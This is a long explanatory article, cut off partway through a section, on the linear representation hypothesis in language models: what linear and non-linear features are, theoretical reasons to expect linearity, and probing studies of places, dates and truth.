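# Evidence for many linear features in language models, and what it says about non-linear ones

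## What counts as a linear feature and what would count as a non-linear one

The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how neural networks, particularly language models, hold information. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists step by step to predict the next piece of text. According to the hypothesis, each concept that matters to the computation, such as the text being in French or a statement in it being false, has its own fixed direction in the space of these lists. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have found many of these directions. Some take this as a reason to doubt that models store much in any other form. Whether that inference holds up depends a good deal on what "linear" and "non-linear" mean, and the literature uses both words in several ways.

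### Activations, features and directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The list has 768 numbers in the small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and thousands in larger models. The vector then passes through a series of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. An *activation* is the vector at one layer for one token. A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a 768-dimensional space, so two activations can be close together, and one activation can lie in a certain direction from zero.

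A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents in its activations. This definition is loose and has proved hard to make precise. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three alternatives. The first counted any function of the input as a feature, which seemed too broad because "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. The second counted only properties that people understand, which seemed too narrow because a network that predicts protein structures might rely on a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed. They provisionally chose the third, which counts properties that would each reliably get their own neuron in a large enough network, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

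A *linear feature* has one fixed direction in activation space. The network multiplies that direction by the feature's strength and adds the result to the rest of the activation. Only this step has to be linear. The property the feature represents can depend on the input in a complicated way. For example, a network might need many layers to detect sarcasm, yet it could still represent sarcasm along a single direction. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a feature as a pattern in the input that is often highly non-linear.

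### Writing a feature in and reading it out

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, put that last step into a formula, which they call *linear representation*:

$$f(\ell) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(\ell)\, a_i$$

Here $\ell$ is a text, $f(\ell)$ is the activation, $z_i(\ell)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in that text, and $a_i$ is a fixed vector, the feature's representation vector. They treat *linear accessibility* as a separate claim. It requires, for each feature, a probe vector $b_i$ whose weighted sum with the activation (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products) lands within a small error of the feature's true strength, on every text in some chosen set:

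$$|\langle b_i, f(\ell)\rangle - z_i(\ell)| < \varepsilon$$

Suppose two made-up features, "cat" and "happy", have the representation vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). A text with cat-strength 2 and happy-strength 3 then has the activation 2(1, 0) + 3(1, 1) = (5, 3). The dot product of this activation with the cat vector is 5 instead of 2, because it includes a contribution from the happy feature. The probe vector (1, −1) gives the correct cat-strength, 5 − 3 = 2, and the probe vector (0, 1) gives the happy-strength, 3. A feature's probe vector can therefore differ from its representation vector, and features can be read exactly even when their representation vectors aren't perpendicular.

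With a third feature, a representation can be linear by the formula and still not linearly accessible. Suppose three representation vectors of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and only one feature is active, at strength 1. Reading each feature with its own vector gives 1 for the active feature and −½ for each of the others. Replacing negative readings with zero gives the right answer, but that step is non-linear. No weighted sum can give the right answer by itself, because the three vectors add up to zero, so any probe's readings of them also add up to zero. A correct probe would have to read 1 for its own feature's vector and 0 for the other two.

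Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which is known as *superposition*. This causes small false readings, which stay tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues presented easy linear reading as a benefit of linear representation, but Garg and colleagues have since proved that requiring features to be linearly readable raises the number of dimensions a network needs, so linear representation does not guarantee linear reading.

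Experimenters rarely test either formula directly. *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, lists three findings that are all called linear representation. First, differences between word vectors can be constant, so king minus queen is parallel to man minus woman. Second, a *linear probe*, a small model, can predict a labelled property from a weighted sum of the activation. Third, *steering*, adding a vector to the activations during a run, can change one attribute of the output without changing the others. One of these findings does not by itself guarantee the other two.

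*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims. For example, if we rescale one entry of the activation so that all its values double, a vector we add to the activation must also double in that entry, while the weight we use to read the entry must halve. A direction for adding and a direction for reading are therefore different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) similarly warns that a probe may separate two classes perfectly even when no consistent direction leads from one to the other.

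### What Olah's correction changed

The 2022 definition conflated two ideas, as Chris Olah, one of its authors, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). One is that features are one-dimensional, each a single number along a line. The other, which Olah chose to keep, is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Linearity in this sense has two conditions. *Composition as addition* means that when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their separate representations. *Intensity as scaling* means that a stronger presence of the same feature gives a longer vector in the same direction.

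Neither condition limits a feature to one dimension. Suppose a model stores a compass bearing $\theta$ with strength $s$, using two perpendicular vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$s\,(\cos\theta \; u + \sin\theta \; v)$$

As the bearing $\theta$ runs from 0 to 360 degrees, the representation traces a circle. It still adds to other features without disturbing them, and doubling the scale $s$ still doubles the vector. Each bearing has its own ray from the origin. Olah describes such a feature as something like a continuous collection of one-dimensional features, each fixed at one point of the shape.

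A researcher who looks only for "north" will find an ordinary direction, will be able to probe for it, and may well be able to steer with it, but none of those results will show that the compass directions form a circle. This complicates any count of linear findings. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) makes the same distinction between a concept such as the days of the week, which may have a curved shape, and an instance such as Monday, which is a linearly separable point on that shape.

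Olah kept addition and scaling in the definition of a linear feature but dropped one-dimensionality, because most interpretability methods could adapt to multi-dimensional features, if they exist, with little change. If features do not add and scale, basic questions would have to be answered again, such as how to interpret a network's weights at all.

"Non-linear" can therefore mean three different things, and evidence for a feature that is non-linear in one sense may not be evidence for features that are non-linear in the other two.

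### Sense (a): several dimensions, still additive

A *multi-dimensional feature*, such as the compass bearing, needs a subspace of two or more dimensions and cannot be split into independent directions. Researchers use the term *feature manifold* when the feature's possible values form a continuous curve or surface.

The definition needs the clause about splitting because any two linear features can be lumped together and called a plane. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) made the clause precise in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their examples are latitude and longitude, which might vary independently, and dog breeds, which could each have their own direction, with only one active at a time. A circle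 can't be divided in either way. The cosine of an angle determines its sine up to the sign, so the coordinates are not independent, and no rotation makes one of them inactive whenever the other is active. Real data seldom meet these conditions exactly, so the paper also defines two scores for how closely a set of points meets them.

Researchers have reported multi-dimensional features in language models, including a circle of weekdays. They are careful about calling these features non-linear, because each one lies within a flat, low-dimensional subspace and is non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension.

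### Sense (b): a code that breaks addition or scaling

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that carries a single state vector from one token to the next, to read a random string of up to nine symbols and then repeat it. In the smallest networks, whose state vectors had 48 or 64 entries, the direction of a stored vector recorded which symbol had appeared, and its size recorded where in the string. Shrinking the vector for "A" therefore moves "A" to a different position instead of making it fainter, so the vector's size does not represent intensity as it would for a linear feature.

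They checked this by editing the stored state and seeing whether the network then repeated the edited string. In those small networks, edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position almost never worked. Edits that rescaled a symbol's vector according to its position worked 83% of the time with 48 entries and 87% with 64. Networks with 512 or more entries developed separate linear subspaces. None of these networks is a transformer language model, so the experiment shows that training can produce a code based on rescaling, at least in small networks, but not how often it does so in the systems people use.

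Some cases are borderline between senses (a) and (b). *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes "value-coding" features, where the position along a direction represents a number such as a coordinate or a cosine. Doubling a cosine of 0.4 gives 0.8, the cosine of another angle, but doubling it again gives 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle. In the compass example, if the length of the vector measures how strongly a bearing is present, the circle is non-linear only in sense (a). If later layers use its coordinates as literal cosines and sines, scaling the vector makes those values wrong, and the feature is also non-linear in sense (b). A plot of the circle looks the same in both cases, so one would have to rescale the activation and observe how the model behaves to tell them apart.

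### Sense (c): out of reach of any weighted sum

The standard illustration uses four points, each an activation with two entries. The first entry, $x$, is +1 if a text is in French and −1 if it is not. The second, $y$, is +1 if the text is a question and −1 if it is not. The feature of interest is their *exclusive-or*, which is present when the text is in French or is a question, but not both.

| $x$ (French) | $y$ (question) | exclusive-or | product $xy$ |
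|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 |

The four points are the corners of a square, with the two "yes" corners diagonally opposite each other. No straight line separates the "yes" corners from the "no" corners. If one did, some expression $w_1x + w_2y + c$ would be positive at both "yes" corners and negative at both "no" corners. Its values at the two "yes" corners add up to $2c$, because the terms in $x$ and $y$ cancel, so $c$ would have to be positive. Its values at the two "no" corners also add up to $2c$, so $c$ would have to be negative as well, which is impossible.

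Adding the product $xy$ to the activation as a third entry lets a flat plane separate the two labels. The product is −1 at both "yes" corners and +1 at both "no" corners, so a weighted sum with weight 0 on $x$ and $y$ and −1 on $xy$ sorts all four correctly. The new entry adds no information, since $x$ and $y$ already determine the answer, but it puts that information in a form that one linear step can extract. The non-linear operations inside a network's layers can compute such an entry, so a feature that is non-linear in sense (c) at one layer can become linearly accessible at the next.

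Features can also be more or less readable. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes features that a flat boundary can separate from features that a weighted sum can read with small error on every input. In the square, the corner for French questions is separable, because $x + y$ exceeds 1 only there. But the correct values are 1 for French questions and 0 for everything else, and no weighted sum, even with a constant added, comes within less than ¼ of them at all four corners. The paper also notes that features that are only separable do not compose. For example, one line can separate the first "yes" corner from the rest and another can separate the second, but no single line can separate the pair from the other two corners.

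### The answer depends on which features one names

The same four points in the two-entry square hold two perfectly linear features, French and question, and one that is non-linear in sense (c). The verdict depends on which property the researcher asks about. This is also true of the compass. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's formula fits the circle exactly with two one-dimensional features if those features are the cosine and sine of the bearing. But no weighted sum can compute the bearing in degrees, because a weighted sum varies smoothly around the circle while the number of degrees jumps from 359 back to 0.

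Elhage and colleagues noted in 2022 that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". If anything can count as a feature, the hypothesis becomes trivial. For example, we could define a separate feature for every possible text, with strength 1 on that text and 0 on all others, and let its representation vector be whatever activation the network produces. The formula for linear representation would then hold for any network, trained or untrained. Nobody would accept these as features, but ruling them out requires a view about which properties are natural or which ones the network uses, and the geometry does not provide one.

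Relations between objects are a less artificial example of the issue. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) uses the example of a picture of a duck on top of a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same total whichever animal is on top. Adding a further feature for "duck on top" would distinguish the two arrangements, but a network that did this for every pair of things would need a vast number of features.

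A successful linear probe also does not settle whether a network has a linear feature. Suppose a network has one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, such as red square, red circle and blue square. A linear probe for "red" will succeed by adding up the red neurons. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal of Anthropic's interpretability researchers, uses this kind of example to argue that such a network should not be said to have a "red" feature. The same question arises in real language models, where probes can read some exclusive-ors of features from the activations. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, proposes experiments to test whether a probe could succeed even if the network had not specifically computed the exclusive-ors.

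### The weak and the strong hypothesis

Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a weak and a strong form of the hypothesis in the 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Under the *weak form*, some or many of the features that networks use correspond to directions; under the *strong form*, all or the vast majority do. Smith regards the weak form as well supported and the strong form as much more speculative.

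Whether a non-linear feature counts against the strong form depends on the sense of "non-linear". If a direction means a single line, then every multi-dimensional feature that a model uses is an exception, and enough of them would refute the claim. If the strong form requires only addition and scaling, circles and other manifolds can be consistent with it, but codes like the one in the small recurrent networks are not. Csordás and colleagues present their result as a counterexample to the strong form on this second reading. Features that are non-linear in sense (c) are harder to judge. At any given layer, there will always be some property that can't be read out linearly, like the exclusive-or in the square, and it counts against the hypothesis only if the network uses that property at that layer.

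Many good examples are enough to support the weak form, and researchers have found many. The strong form also covers everything else in the network, including features that nobody has named or looked for, and Smith doubts that a long list of linear cases supports it much. This raises the question of how much the confirmed linear features should change our expectations about features not yet examined.

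## Why theory leads researchers to expect linear features

How much confirmed linear features should change someone's mind depends partly on what they expected beforehand. Many interpretability researchers expected linear features from the start, because of arguments about how transformers compute, how much an activation can hold and what next-token training favours. The arguments don't all apply to the same layers, and they count against some senses of "non-linear" much more than others.

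### What a layer writes and what the next layer reads

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is multiplying vectors by fixed matrices, with simple non-linear steps in between. Elhage and colleagues therefore called linear representations the natural format for such networks and gave three reasons.

One reason to expect linear features is how a layer produces its output. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the activation, which is larger when the activation better matches the neuron's weights. In the simplest design, the neuron replaces a negative sum with zero. The layer then multiplies the neuron's output by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. A neuron that detects questions therefore adds a vector in the same direction for every question, and a longer vector for a clearer question.

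Linear features are also easier for the next layer to read. Each neuron there starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can respond to a linearly accessible feature in a single step. If the feature is non-linear in sense (c), like the exclusive-or in the square, some layer first has to convert it into a linearly accessible form.

The third reason is that linear features help a model generalise. Suppose a model has learned from English text that answers usually follow questions. If "French" and "question" have separate directions, the weights that respond to the question direction will also work on French questions, even if the training data contained few of them. If the model instead used an unrelated pattern for each combination of features, it would have to learn each case separately, and 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations.

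The three reasons count mainly against codes that break addition or scaling and against features that no weighted sum can recover. Even for these, Elhage and colleagues offered the inefficiency of non-linear codes as an intuition and had not measured it in large models. The reasons count little against features that are non-linear only in sense (a). For example, a few neurons can together write the cosine and sine of a compass bearing along two perpendicular vectors, and a later neuron can detect "roughly north" with one weighted sum.

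### Interference from other active features

The small false readings that superposition causes provide a further argument. The overlap between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero and typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, as Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi point out in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024). With 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016. If 50 other features are active, each at strength 1 and in a random direction, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical total is

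$$\sqrt{\frac{50}{4096}} \approx 0.11$$

So the typical interference is about 0.11 of a feature's strength. If a later layer treats any reading above half that strength as "present", it would mistake only about three in a million absent features for present ones by chance, since the threshold is about 4.5 times the typical interference.

A disturbance of 0.11 shifts a linear reading by 0.11 whether the feature is weak or strong. If the meaning instead depends on the square of the reading, the same disturbance changes the result by 0.01 when the feature's true strength is 0, and by 0.67 when it is 3. The error then depends on the feature's own value as well as on everything else in the activation, which makes it hard for later layers to correct. Codes with sharp jumps are worse, because a small disturbance that crosses a jump changes the decoded value completely. These problems favour linear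 codes more strongly as more features are active at once.

The argument is informal, and it applies to codes in which a small change in the activation means a large change in the feature. A circular code does not have this property. If the compass bearing lies on a circle of radius 1, an error of 0.11 along the circle shifts the bearing by about 6 degrees, so interference affects the circle no more than it affects two ordinary linear features. Non-linear steps can also remove interference. In the example, subtracting 0.3 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero would set the readings for nearly all the absent features to zero. Elhage and colleagues say this kind of filtering helps make superposition workable.

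### How many features fit

If linear codes had too little room, networks would be under pressure to use something else. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions $d$ a layer needs to store $m$ features when at most $k$ are active in any one text. They assumed linear storage throughout and compared two ways of reading:

| Reading method | Dimensions that suffice, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| one weighted sum per feature | $k^2 \log m$ |
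| any procedure, including non-linear ones | $k \log(m/k)$ |

Garg and colleagues proved the result in the first line. They also proved that linear reading cannot do much better, because it needs at least about $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ dimensions. The second line comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. Of all the combinations of features that could have produced the activation, this method picks the one with the smallest total strength.

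The square arises because the guarantee must hold for every possible text. If each overlap between features is at most $\mu$, then $k$ active features can disturb a reading by up to $k\mu$ when their effects all have the same sign. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, every overlap must stay below $\varepsilon/k$. Since random overlaps shrink only as $1/\sqrt{d}$, the number of dimensions $d$ has to grow with $(k/\varepsilon)^2$. The factor $\log m$ appears because the largest overlap among many random pairs is bigger than a typical one. The lower bound holds because, with too few dimensions, some feature must have at least $2k$ others that each disturb its reading by more than $\varepsilon/k$. At least $k$ of those disturb it in the same direction, so a text containing exactly these $k$ produces an error above $\varepsilon$.

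Keeping errors small in every case is a much stricter requirement than keeping them small on typical texts. For a million features, with 50 active at once and errors below ½, the construction in the proof uses about 550,000 dimensions. But with random directions in just 4,096 dimensions, the typical error is only 0.11. A trained network can probably tolerate rare failures, so the worst-case figure is weak evidence of how many features a real model can use.

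Adding a constant to each weighted sum and applying an activation function does not improve the bound. Both steps preserve the order of the readings, so if the outputs separate texts with a feature from texts without it, the weighted sum already separated them.

The bounds show that for a fixed $k$, the number of linear features that fit can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which addresses the objection that there would not be room for them. Elhage and colleagues had noted, however, that if each feature is active in a fixed share of texts, adding features also raises $k$, and the number that fits then grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

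But the comparison of $k^2$ with $k$ is between two ways of reading a linear code. Garg and colleagues left open what a layer could hold if it also stored features non-linearly, so their results show that linear codes are feasible, but not that linear codes are better than the alternatives. They also point out that the next layer can compute only as many weighted sums as it has neurons, so it cannot read out exponentially many features one by one and must be doing something more.

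### Linearity from next-token training

A different kind of argument starts from the training task. At its last layer, a language model gives each possible next token a score, the dot product of a vector $f(x)$ for the text so far and a vector $g(y)$ for the token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It follows that the log-odds of two tokens depend only on the difference between their vectors:

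$$\ln\frac{p(\text{king}\mid x)}{p(\text{queen}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})\big)$$

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, combined this formula with a simple model of language in which hidden yes-or-no concepts underlie every text and every token. For example, the text "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not which gender it has. Once the gender is also chosen, the word must be "king" or "queen" accordingly.

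If the odds of male against female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, then king minus queen must have the same dot product with each of those context vectors as man minus woman. The two differences are therefore the same within the space that those context vectors span, so gender has one direction there.

Jiang and colleagues call the equal-odds condition stringent. It holds if all concepts are independent, but in real text the odds of "he" and "she" vary with the profession under discussion. Their second proof does not need the condition. Some contexts determine the gender, and after those the probability of a token with the wrong gender should be zero. Softmax reaches zero only when the difference in scores is infinite, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors,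 then has a known tendency to settle on the direction that separates the two groups by the widest margin. There is only one such direction, so the difference vectors of all the word pairs turn towards it.

The second proof covers a simplified part of the training problem, with one concept at a time and the context vectors held fixed. A companion result covers the case where both sets of vectors change, provided they start out perpendicular and equally long. Jiang and colleagues then trained small models on artificial data with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them. Difference vectors for the same concept had average cosine similarities between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Linearity therefore appeared even when the concepts were not independent.

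In LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, the difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence aligned better with the difference between French and Spanish words than with unrelated word pairs. But the similarities were much lower than in the simulation. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of real language, and add that abstract concepts may not be one-dimensional.

This approach is limited because its model of language contains only yes-or-no concepts. The two values of such a concept always define a line, and the proofs show that this line has the same direction for different words. The model doesn't include concepts with seven values in a cycle, like the day of the week, so the proofs give no reason to doubt that such a concept would form a circle.

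### Perpendicular concepts and the causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) sets out conditions under which the evidence from word-vector differences, probes and steering agrees. The log-odds formula already connects word-vector differences to probes, because it makes the "king" vector minus the "queen" vector a linear probe for how strongly a text favours "king" over "queen".

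Connecting both to steering requires a choice of geometry, since the model's behaviour does not fix the angles between its vectors. Doubling one entry in every context vector and halving it in every token vector changes the angles but none of the predictions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the general case as

$$g(y) = A\big(\gamma(y)-\bar\gamma_0\big), \qquad \ell(x) = A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$$

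Here $\gamma(y)$ and $\lambda(x)$ are the original token and context vectors, $A$ is any invertible matrix and $\bar\gamma_0$ is any fixed vector. The matrix cancels in the dot product. The fixed vector changes every token's score by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same.

Park and colleagues chose the geometry so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Gender and language, for example, can vary independently because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They called this way of measuring angles the *causal inner product*, and proved that, given enough such concepts, it makes the direction for reading a concept the same as the direction for steering it. In practice, they subtracted the average token vector and rescaled the space so that the vocabulary spreads equally in all directions (whitening). In LLaMA-2 they found directions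 for gender, translation, plurals and the relation between a country and its capital, among others, but not for the relation between a part and its whole.

A follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal". It reported that in Google's Gemma-2B, the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the direction for "animal", and sets of categories form regular shapes.

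In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Golechha and Nandi (2024) repeated the analysis with other concepts and found the same perpendicularity almost everywhere. Words for joy, which should lie on the negative side of a sadness direction, clustered around zero. Invented categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", produced the same geometric patterns as the animal categories. Golechha and colleagues later found these patterns in random, untrained token vectors.

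Whitening pushes all token vectors towards being perpendicular to each other, and random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so overlaps between concepts would count as evidence only if they were clearly smaller than the $1/\sqrt{d}$ expected by chance. A feature's probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors don't have to be nearly perpendicular to each other. The "cat" and "happy" vectors were readable without being perpendicular, and Garg and colleagues constructed a code in which all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction and probes can still read every feature.

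The criticism undermines only the use of perpendicular directions as a sign that a model has organised its concepts linearly. It does not affect the more basic finding that difference vectors for the same concept align. Jiang and colleagues found that they align noticeably in LLaMA-2, and chance would not make king minus queen parallel to man minus woman. The proof that reading and steering directions agree also still holds.

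### The proofs cover the last layer, the evidence comes from the middle

Both sets of proofs rest on the formula that directly combines a context vector with a token vector, which applies only at the last layer. Earlier activations pass through more non-linear layers before they affect any token's probability, so the proofs do not constrain them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found a mismatch between this theory and experimental results. Probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers. For example, a study of six properties, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, got its best results at the 15th of 28 layers. The non-linear representations in the survey came most often from the last layer.

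Lee and colleagues list this as an open problem. The last activation may only need to determine the next token, so it can drop information that earlier layers needed, such as truthfulness, but this explanation doesn't come from the proofs. The efficiency and interference arguments also apply to middle layers, since those layers read their inputs through weighted sums too. The theoretical case for linear features in the middle layers, where researchers find them, therefore rests mainly on these informal arguments.

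Arguments from the architecture alone can't explain why some relations are linear and others are not, because they apply equally to both. The survey describes work on linear maps that take the model's vector for one member of a related pair to its vector for the other. Such maps worked for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both relations well. Linear maps tended to appear when the two members of a pair often occurred together in the training data.

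### A non-linear code that stores more

Elhage and colleagues themselves describe a code that beats linear storage. It packs two numbers $x$ and $y$, each between 0 and 1, into a single number $t$:

$$t = \frac{\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y}{Z}$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and $Z$ is a whole number. With $Z = 3$, the code records the exact value of $y$ and which third of its range $x$ falls in. For $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0.8$, $3x$ rounds down to 1 and $t = 1.8/3 = 0.6$. To decode, a network multiplies $t$ by 3 to get 1.8. The whole part, 1, means $x$ is in the middle third, and the remainder, 0.8, is $y$. If $x$ and $y$ are independent and spread evenly, the average squared error over the pair is one ninth that of the best linear scheme using one number. The code is non-linear in sense (b), because doubling $t$ does not double $x$ or $y$.

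Networks cannot compute the sudden jumps in this formula, but they can approximate them with steep slopes. Elhage and colleagues found that even a fairly rough approximation beat linear compression, but they doubt that models use such codes widely. Packing and unpacking would take about 36 neurons for this one pair, it might be hard for gradient descent to make the two steps match, and the network would have to unpack the numbers before computing with them. Large models have thousands of neurons in each layer, so they could do this for some pairs but hardly for millions.

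Interference is also a problem. A disturbance of 0.11 moves $t$ from 0.6 to 0.71, which decodes to the top third for $x$ and 0.13 for $y$. A network could protect the code by storing $t$ with a longer vector, but that would disturb the other features more.

These drawbacks don't rule out non-linear compression, since a transformer with dozens of layers has room to pack information early and unpack it much later. Elhage and colleagues suspect that superposition works better in large models, but allow that non-linear compression might be competitive there. Non-linear compression can also mislead researchers who use linear tools. For the example code with $Z = 3$, the best linear probe on $t$ accounts for 79% of the variation in $x$ but only 11% of the variation in $y$. A researcher would probably report $x$ as a linear feature and conclude that the network barely represents $y$, even though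 it stores $y$ exactly and $x$ only approximately.

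## Reading named concepts out of activations with probes

Most claims that a language model represents a named concept linearly, such as a city's latitude or the truth of a statement, come from probes. The earlier examples of the packed number $t$ and the coloured shapes illustrated that a linear probe can miss stored information, and that a successful one does not prove that the model has a linear feature. Studies differ in how much evidence they collected beyond probing.

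### Word analogies

Researchers looked for directions in word vectors long before they looked for them in transformers. GloVe, a method from 2014, gives each word one fixed vector, based on which words occur near it in a large body of text. To complete the analogy "France is to Paris as Spain is to what?", researchers computed Paris − France + Spain and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. This gives "Madrid" if the difference between a capital's vector and its country's vector is about the same for every country.

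Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe scored 75% on one analogy test but below 30% on BATS, a larger test from 2016. They conclude that linear structure depends on the model, the test set and the linguistic features studied. Someone who had seen only the first result would have greatly overestimated how many relations between words are linear, and a list of successful probes could mislead in the same way.

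### Training and scoring a probe

A language model's activation for "Paris" changes with the surrounding text, so researchers usually train a probe on many examples. They choose a property whose value they already know for each text, run the texts through the model and save the activations at one layer, often at the last token. They fit the probe to some of the examples and test it on the rest.

If the property is a number $y$, a common choice is ridge regression, which looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

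$$\sum_i \big(y_i - \langle w, f(\ell_i)\rangle\big)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error over the training texts, and the second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in $y$ that the probe accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average $y$. For a yes-or-no property, logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5.

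A probe's score means little unless it is measured on new examples. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can match any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 training examples, unless the activations line up in some special way.

Even when a linear probe scores well, the activations may hold more information about the property that no weighted sum can extract. Researchers can check this by training a non-linear probe, such as a small neural network, on the same data. In the square with the French texts and the questions, the best linear classifier for the exclusive-or gets three of the four corners right and linear regression has an $R^2$ of 0, while a small neural network gets all four right. A gap like this is the typical sign of a property that is non-linear in sense (c). If both probes do badly, the model may not have the information.

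A tie between a linear probe and a slightly more flexible one is harder to interpret. It suggests that a weighted sum recovers everything the more flexible probe can find. But it is not evidence against multi-dimensional features, because a linear probe can recover both coordinates of a point on a circle.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, made this comparison with six sets of names. They fed each name to the Llama-2 models and saved the activation at its last token. The probes then had to predict a place's latitude and longitude, or a date: when a historical figure died, when a song, film or book came out, or when a newspaper published a headline. The non-linear probe was a neural network with one layer of 256 neurons. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the $R^2$ scores on new names were:

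| Names | Number of names | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Across three sizes of Llama-2, the non-linear probe scored higher than the linear one in 9 of 18 comparisons, never by more than 0.02. It scored lower in the other nine, once by almost 0.10. The non-linear probe is a network of 256 neurons that can reproduce any linear probe, so its lower scores must come from how it was trained, most likely from overfitting. The results rule out a large amount of extra non-linear information that a small network could learn to read from a few tens of thousands of examples. Both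 probes could have missed information encoded in a more complex way.

The low scores for New York probably reflect gaps in the models' knowledge. Many of the places are obscure, the linear probe's score rose from 0.219 in the smallest model to 0.359 in the largest, and the non-linear probe scored lower than the linear one at every model size.

Gurnee and Tegmark also raised an objection to their own result. Suppose a model has no latitude direction, only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could weight each country's direction by its average latitude. It would put every city at the centre of its country and score well on a world map, but the coordinates would come from the probe's training labels.

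To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true position than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. In the largest model, leaving a country out raised the error for its places from 0.071 to 0.164. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right position relative to the others but at the wrong coordinates. They call this weak evidence that the models have spatial features of their own, since a hierarchy of yes-or-no features for regions that cross national borders could produce the same pattern.

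Both explanations are linear, and a probe can add up directions for regions just as it could add up the neurons for red shapes. We therefore can't use the $R^2$ score to determine how many linear features the model has or what they are.

### True and false statements

A probe for truth faces a similar problem, because many other properties correlate with truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple, uncontroversial statements about things such as which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. Some sets contained the same statements with "not" added.

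Likelihood alone does not explain the results of the truth probes. "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and likely, but after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gave "France" the highest probability of any country, which would make the sentence false. Across the negated Spanish translations, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was −0.89. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on this kind of data.

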